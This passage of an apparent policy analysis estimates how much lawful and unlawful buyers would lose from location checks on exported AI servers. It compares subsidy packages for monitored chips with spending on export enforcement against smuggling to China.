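The first term is the average outcome, and the second is a deduction for uncertainty. Uncertainty about the score explains very little of the refusal, because the estimate of *γ*, the aversion to risk, was only 0.000098. At that value, a driver facing an even chance of paying $50 more or $50 less than expected would pay (0.000098 ÷ 2) × 50² ≈ $0.12 to avoid the gamble.

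The researchers then compared the number of drivers who stood to gain financially from signing up with the number who did sign up. They used the shortfall to measure drivers' dislike of being monitored. The insurer had changed its sign-up discount over time, which helped the researchers put a dollar value on that dislike.

The result was the average loss of $93 mentioned earlier, with half of drivers losing between $80 and $105. This part of the study covered 283,000 drivers in three Midwestern states. The average loss was 12% of a year's premium for liability insurance, which pays for harm to other people, and about 7% of the average driver's whole annual premium in the larger sample.

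The study acknowledges a weakness in its method, which assumes that drivers know their own risk and have sensible expectations about the discounts. If many good drivers wrongly expected a surcharge, the model would count their mistake as dislike of monitoring. The $93 is therefore the extra gain the average driver needed to expect before signing up, whatever the reason.

When Jin and Vasserman simulated the insurer's most profitable prices, the sign-up discount rose from 4.6% to 22.1%, but the share of all drivers in the market who accepted monitoring rose only from 3.0% to 4.4%. The insurer would also have shared less of its later savings with safe drivers, which limited the increase. Even so, the simulation suggests a much larger inducement may attract few additional people.

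Penalising drivers who refused monitoring also worked poorly. The best surcharge was 2.7%, because drivers could switch insurers. Nvidia's customers, by contrast, have few alternatives.

### What carries over to chips

Some of the $93 reflects the burden of driving differently, which has no equivalent in a location check. The insurer's device records how people drive, and they have to slow down and brake more gently to get a good score. An honest cloud company passes a location check by leaving its servers where they are. A check on how much or what kind of computing a company does would be a closer parallel, because it might make the company turn away some customers or jobs.

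Companies also make such decisions differently from households. A driver may ignore a good offer because spending an evening reading about it is too much effort to save $93. A company buying 500 servers for $275 million can pay someone to study an offer. But a company may have more to lose from an intrusive check because, unlike a household, it has trade secrets and customers' files to protect.

A location check could also last longer, for the life of the server, whereas drivers kept the device for six months at most. Some of the burden on drivers, such as learning about the scheme, arises only once, but discomfort at being watched might continue for years.

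The main difficulty with the sovereign cloud is that customers are buying protection from foreign law and foreign decisions, which is much broader than freedom from monitoring. Many fear that a provider could cut off their service altogether, a power that a location check does not give anyone. heise online's *Cloud dependency* reports a survey of 155 managers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, in which 83% of companies thought such a cutoff was realistic.

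The insurance study is a better guide to behaviour. If cloud companies resemble drivers, they will be more careful while someone is checking than afterwards, which is another reason to repeat location checks. As with chips, refusal was only weak evidence of wrongdoing. Riskier drivers were more likely to refuse, but so many drivers refused that most of them can't have been unusually dangerous.

### A range for *m*

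These measurements allow a rough estimate of *m*, the loss from being monitored, for lawful companies. The estimate rests on three assumptions:

- The company's willingness to pay is proportional to what it spends on computing. An eight-chip server costs $550,000 to buy and, on the earlier guess, $240,000 to run for four years, or $790,000 in total.
- For full protection from foreign oversight, a typical company would pay up to 5% of that, in line with the average calculated from Bitkom's survey. A strongly concerned company would pay 10–20%, like the 12% of companies that accepted such a price increase.
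- A location check causes between a tenth and a half of that concern, and a check on the kind of use causes all of it.

The last assumption is a guess, and it affects the result most. For a strongly concerned company, the upper limit for a location check is $790,000 × 20% × 50% = $79,000, or 14% of the purchase price.

| Company | *m* for a location check | *m* for a check on kind of use |
|---|---|---|
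| Typical | $0–$20,000 (0–4% of server price) | $0–$40,000 (0–7%) |
| Strongly concerned | $8,000–$79,000 (1–14%) | $79,000–$158,000 (14–29%) |

The car-insurance study gives a partial check on the last column, because its device recorded how people drove. If companies disliked monitoring as much as drivers did, at 7–12% of the bill, *m* would be $55,000 to $95,000 per server. That is above the range for a typical company and overlaps the bottom of the range for a concerned one. The survey may therefore understate how much typical companies would mind a check on use, though the drivers' figure also includes the effort of driving carefully.

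The lower half of each range seems more likely for a location check that only answers timing signals. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence also reports how busy the chips are, so the upper half may suit it better. The $80,000 loss in the earlier mandate example would be unusually high for a location check on a lawful company, though not impossible.

A neocloud's *m* depends partly on its customers. Suppose they resemble the German companies in Bitkom's survey, and a location check drives away a tenth of the 12% who would pay more for protection. The neocloud would lose 1.2% of its rent, or about $12,000 on a server that earns $1 million over four years. That falls within the range for a typical company, but a neocloud that specialises in banks or hospitals could lose several times as much.

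The estimate does not cover ministries or national AI companies. Bitkom surveyed businesses, most of which would suffer a commercial loss if a foreign provider failed them. A government that fears losing control of its defence or tax systems might refuse checks at any price in this table.

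## An estimate for each type of buyer

A location check probably costs a typical lawful company less than $20,000 per server, which has to be compared with what governments and vendors could offer in return. The figures below are for one eight-chip B300 server, which costs $550,000 in the United States, over four years of use.

### What a realistic package is worth

Suppose a cloud company can buy 100 servers without monitoring. If it accepts location checks, the central package lets it buy 125 servers and get them 45 days sooner. It also gets a 5% subsidy and vendor support that prevents ten days of downtime a year.

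The value of a faster licence depends on how long the hardware takes to arrive. A six-month licensing process need not delay a B300, which takes at least that long to arrive. But GB300 orders take 14 to 26 weeks, according to a China Times report that Stan cites, so the same process could delay one by up to 12 weeks. The midpoint between no delay and 12 weeks is roughly 45 days, and each day saved is worth about $640.

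A larger quota is worth more. An extra server would earn about $210,000 after purchase and running costs if it rented for half the November 2026 rate. The profit on the 25 extra servers, spread over all 125 monitored servers, comes to $42,000 per server.

That $210,000 already includes everything an extra server earns, so adding the benefit of its earlier arrival or better reliability would count some of that money twice. The licence and service figures therefore apply only to the 100 servers the company could have bought anyway. In the high case, where the quota doubles, applying them to the extra servers too would overstate the total by about $57,000.

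| Dollars per monitored server | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster licence (0, 45 or 90 days) | 0 | 23,000 | 29,000 |
| Larger quota (0%, 25% or 100% more servers) | 0 | 42,000 | 105,000 |
| Subsidy (2%, 5% or 10%) | 11,000 | 27,500 | 55,000 |
| Vendor service (5, 10 or 20 fewer days of downtime a year) | 14,000 | 22,000 | 28,000 |
| Total | 25,000 | 114,500 | 217,000 |

The central package is worth about 21% of the server's price, but the subsidy is the only part that costs the government much cash. Few companies would get all the high values. The low column fits a company whose data centre is full and whose chips are stuck in Nvidia's queue anyway. Some companies would get even less. According to Stan, Nvidia has reportedly stopped shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and a fast licence is worth nothing to a company that Nvidia won't supply.

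### How the package compares with what each buyer needs

In the next table, "measured" means someone observed the price or rule, though the prices are asking prices that perhaps nobody has paid. "Inferred" means calculated from data about something else, usually with a guess involved. "Assumed" means guessed. The last column is derived from the others.

| Type of buyer | Best alternative | Loss from monitoring | Required inducement | Package on offer | Is it enough? |
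|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial | The same server without the check (assumed) | $0–$20,000 (inferred) | Up to $26,000 (inferred) | $25,000–$217,000 (assumed) | Yes |
| Lawful but wary of foreign control | The same server without the check (assumed) | Companies: $8,000–$79,000 (inferred). Ministries: unknown | Companies: up to $85,000 (inferred). Ministries: unknown | $25,000–$217,000 (assumed) | Usually for companies, doubtful for ministries |
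| Excluded because of nationality | Smuggled server at $3 million (measured) | Up to $158,000, with a check on use (assumed) | About −$2.3 million (inferred) | None, as the rules bar the sale (measured) | No, but legal access alone would be |
| Intermediary | Diverting the server (inferred) | Resale profit of $0.6–$2.45 million (inferred) | $0.3–$2.35 million (assumed) | $25,000–$217,000 (assumed) | No |
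| Forbidden use | Smuggled server at $3 million (measured) | The server's whole value, with a check on use (assumed) | At least $556,000 (inferred) | None, as the rules bar the sale (measured) | No |

Nobody has measured how much any of the five types of buyer would lose from monitoring. For ordinary companies this hardly matters, because the central package is more than four times the most they would need.

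It matters a great deal for ministries. Many of them don't rent out computing, so they would earn nothing from a larger quota or an earlier delivery, and the subsidy and service together are worth only about $55,000. The Gulf deals don't show whether that is enough, because they only give a rough upper limit of $130,000 to $330,000 per server on G42's loss from being monitored. G42 accepted closer oversight partly to get permission to buy the chips at all, so a ministry that can already buy them might turn down the package.

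The figure for excluded firms comes from surveys of German companies, and a Chinese company may mind American monitoring much more. But a lawful server would save the Chinese company $2.45 million, so it would need a payment only if it minded monitoring about fifteen times as much as the figure implies.

The range for intermediaries covers two cases, both assuming a 10% chance of losing $1 million per server. An operator with a real data centre might keep a quarter of the black-market premium, or about $610,000, and would give up $210,000 of honest profit by diverting the server. It would therefore need about $300,000 to stay honest. A shell company that kept the whole premium would need $2.35 million.

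A weapons laboratory could not use a monitored server for its own work, so the inducement would have to cover at least the server's full price plus compliance costs. If the monitoring checked only location and the laboratory kept its servers in a permitted country, it would need almost no inducement to accept the server, but the government would learn nothing about the laboratory's work.

### Assumptions that change a verdict

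#### The black-market premium

Two verdicts depend on the premium, and it pushes them in opposite directions.

| Required inducement | End of 2025 (premium of $70,000) | April 2026 ($450,000) | Early December 2026 ($2.45 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded firm, if it had a lawful offer | $94,000 | −$286,000 | −$2.3 million |
| Operator with a real data centre | −$290,000 | −$200,000 | $300,000 |
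| Shell company | −$30,000 | $350,000 | $2.35 million |

At the end of 2025, an excluded firm that strongly disliked monitoring would have needed a payment to accept it, and the central package would just have covered that payment. At that time, honest renting was more profitable for an operator than diversion. Diversion became more profitable when the premium passed about $1.24 million, some time between June and October 2026.

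The December column relies on asking prices. If buyers actually pay half the $3 million, the premium is $950,000, and an operator with a data centre still does better by staying honest. A shell company would divert the server at either price.

#### The supply of Chinese chips

A lawful offer looks attractive to excluded firms partly because Chinese chips are scarce. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that its share could be around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. But Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese chips, according to a Reuters report that 方 cites. That may be only because they can't get Nvidia's chips.

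An excluded firm would need a payment to choose a monitored B300 only if Chinese hardware that did the same work cost less than about $714,000, which is the B300's price plus the most the firm would lose from monitoring and compliance. If China made enough chips to export them in large numbers, wary ministries elsewhere would also have a new unmonitored alternative.

#### Monitoring use as well as location

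If the check also covered what the chips do, a typical company would need up to $46,000 to accept it, which the central package still covers. A strongly concerned company would need $85,000 to $164,000. The central package is in the middle of that range, so it would persuade only some of these companies. For a bank or a hospital, the type of check may therefore matter more than the size of the reward.

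#### Legal access for excluded firms

This assumption matters most, because it turns a "no" into a "yes" without any payment. There are some signs of change. According to 方, President Trump has said that the United States might allow sales of Blackwell chips to China within two or three years, once newer hardware is out. 财经杂志 reports that the two governments also agreed on 24 September 2026 to start a dialogue on AI. But Beijing would have to approve the imports too, and it let in few of the H200s that Washington had licensed.

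Wide legal access would also reduce its own benefit, because the price of smuggled servers would fall as lawful ones reached China. If the premium dropped back to $70,000, the firms that most disliked oversight would again need $94,000, and smuggled servers would again be a cheap way to avoid it. Only the first few firms would therefore gain the $2.3 million saving, and Washington would still have to police smuggling after it opened the legal route.

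### How much computing each type holds

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. All five are ordinary commercial buyers.

China has 11% of the world's AI computing capacity as measured by electrical power, according to Epoch AI data used in Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. Its share of actual computing is lower because Chinese chips use more power for the same work. Epoch AI says the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in known smuggling allegations equal about a quarter of what China bought lawfully or made itself, so the lawful total is about 1.2 million. If the median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is 3% of the world's capacity, the world has about 22 million. China's lawful share is then 5–6%, and smuggled chips bring it to about 9%.

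| Type of buyer | Share of world AI computing, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial | 71%, plus most of the 20% that neither the five companies nor China holds |
| Lawful but wary of foreign control | Probably a few percent (assumed) |
| Excluded because of nationality | About 9%, a third of it smuggled (inferred) |
| Intermediary | Almost none at any one time, though about 3% had passed through to China (inferred) |
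| Forbidden use | Unknown, and probably included in the other rows |

The second row is little more than a guess. For scale, the 70,000 chips that the US government authorised for G42 and Humain in November 2025 would add about 1% if each were as powerful as a B300.

These shares are based on ownership. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so ByteDance's cluster in Norway counts as Nscale's. Chinese developers therefore use more computing power than they own. If the Institute for Progress is right, the difference may be a million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

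Most of the world's computing belongs to companies that need little or no inducement, and most of it is also out of reach of an export scheme. According to Epoch AI, 72% of AI computing since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Inducements for exported chips could apply only to the remaining 18% or so.

The risk is concentrated in a much smaller share, the smuggled 3%, so a scheme that monitored the other 97% of the world's chips could miss all the ones it was meant to find. The smuggled chips provide about as much computing as Elon Musk's company xAI had at the end of 2025, and more than six times as much as the 100,000 H100s typically needed to train a leading model. Smugglers sold them to many buyers, so no single laboratory is likely to have most of them.

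### What it costs to move one more server

Suppose a government pays a 10% subsidy on 100,000 monitored servers. At $55,000 each, that costs $5.5 billion. If 5% of the servers would otherwise have been unmonitored and all of their owners switch, the subsidy moves 5,000 servers:

$5.5 billion ÷ 5,000 = $1.1 million per server moved

That is twice the price of the server. The cost per server moved is the subsidy divided by the share of servers it moves. If 20% of the servers would otherwise have been unmonitored, the cost is $275,000 per server moved, and if only 1% would have been, it is $5.5 million. If half of the reluctant owners refuse the subsidy, the cost in the original example rises to about $2.1 million.

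The estimates by buyer type give a similar picture. Suppose that 88% of the 100,000 servers belong to typical companies and 12% to strongly concerned ones, like the share of German companies that would accept a 10–20% higher price for a protected cloud. A payment of $26,000 per server would persuade all the typical companies. To persuade the rest, the government would have to raise the payment to $85,000 for everyone:

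| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| An extra $59,000 for each of 88,000 servers already monitored | $5.2 billion |
| $85,000 for each of 12,000 additional servers | $1.0 billion |
| Total | $6.2 billion |
| Cost per additional server | $518,000 |

The government would thus spend six times what the concerned companies actually needed.

The share of lawful buyers that a subsidy could sway is probably shrinking, because more of them will have to comply anyway. Nvidia will require foreign neoclouds to use its tracking tool. Malaysia has also told 117 approved data-centre projects to comply with the American remote-access rule, according to a Financial Times report that Stan cites.

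### The same money spent on enforcement

At the Congressional Budget Office's average cost, $5.5 billion would pay for about 5,700 more BIS employees for four years, which is probably far more than the agency could use. A more realistic programme of 400 extra investigators and inspectors would cost $384 million over four years. Landmark servers would add $50 million for the largest network in the IAPS estimate that Transformer cites.

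This $434 million programme would match the subsidy's cost per server if it stopped smugglers from moving 395 servers over four years. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers moved 280,000 chips to China in 2025, or 35,000 eight-chip servers. If smuggling continued at that rate, the programme would have to stop only 0.3% of it. At the bottom of Epoch AI's range, 110,000 chips a year, it would still have to stop only 0.7%.

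The two programmes would also affect different buyers. The subsidy mostly persuades lawful companies that disliked the check to accept it, so the government learns where some honest users keep their chips. Each server that enforcement stops would otherwise have gone to a barred buyer. If the aim is to keep chips away from forbidden uses, stopping those servers is worth more.

Some leads cost very little to find. Epoch AI compared trade records and found that China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 5,800 servers at $550,000 each, more than the subsidy would move. CNAS (2025) proposes that companies notify BIS whenever they export, re-export or transfer ownership of a controlled chip, which would give investigators more records to compare.

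Counting chips can also give investigators a place to start. Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch AI, reported that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies illegal diversion, and the count does not show where the remaining chips are.

Money may not be the main obstacle, though. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reports claims that senior Commerce Department officials held up smuggling cases and that the department's investigators turned to the FBI. If the claims are true, another 400 staff might achieve little until the department's leaders let them pursue cases. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* says that penalties are rising while government training and outreach for companies have slowed, so some honest exporters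 may break rules that nobody has explained to them.

Enforcement also becomes harder as it succeeds, because when smugglers move fewer servers, the price in China rises and they earn more on each server they still move. The first few hundred servers should therefore be much cheaper to stop than the last few thousand.

### Offers that sort buyers and offers that attract diverters

An honest cloud company keeps a server for years, while a diverter needs it only until the sale. Benefits that arrive slowly are therefore worth much more to the honest company.

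| Offer | Dollars per server to an honest cloud company | Dollars per server to a diverter |
|---|---|---|
| 5% subsidy, paid at purchase | 27,500 | 27,500 |
| 5% subsidy, paid over four years after successful checks | Slightly under 27,500 | Close to zero |
| Vendor service for four years | 28,000 | Close to zero |
| Licence 45 days sooner | 29,000 | At least 7,000 |
| Permission to buy one extra server | 210,000 | 510,000–2,350,000 |

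The figures for a diverter assume that it expects to get around the check. A faster licence saves it about $7,000 in interest, and is worth more if it can use the time to buy and sell another batch. Permission to buy more servers is the most valuable offer for both kinds of company, but it is worth more than twice as much to the diverter. A government that offered only a larger quota would attract diverters, the buyers it most wants to avoid.

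Paying the subsidy in yearly instalments would not persuade a diverter to stay honest, since no realistic subsidy comes close to the resale profit, but it would let the government stop paying a buyer who diverts chips. The government should also withhold the first instalment until the chips have responded from the approved site, because timing checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

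Exemptions for small orders are easy to abuse. Taiwanese prosecutors say an order of eight or more servers triggers a site inspection by the manufacturer, according to 财经杂志, so a group of shell companies could avoid inspection by ordering seven each. The Diffusion Rule's licence-free allowance had the same weakness. Inspecting large orders isn't always enough either. A broker called William arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 chips for a Chinese appliance company. The order was big enough to require a visit from Nvidia's staff, but Epoch AI still counts the chips among the alleged diversions.

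None of these offers distinguishes an excluded firm with harmless plans from a weapons laboratory, since both now buy smuggled servers. Offering a lawful server on the condition that its use is closely inspected might distinguish them. The harmless firm would save more than $2 million by accepting, while the laboratory would have to keep buying on the black market for its real work. Some harmless firms would still refuse, either on Beijing's orders or because they expected Washington to withdraw the offer. But investigators would have much better reason than they have today to suspect a Chinese company that kept paying $3 million for a server it could lawfully buy for $550,000.
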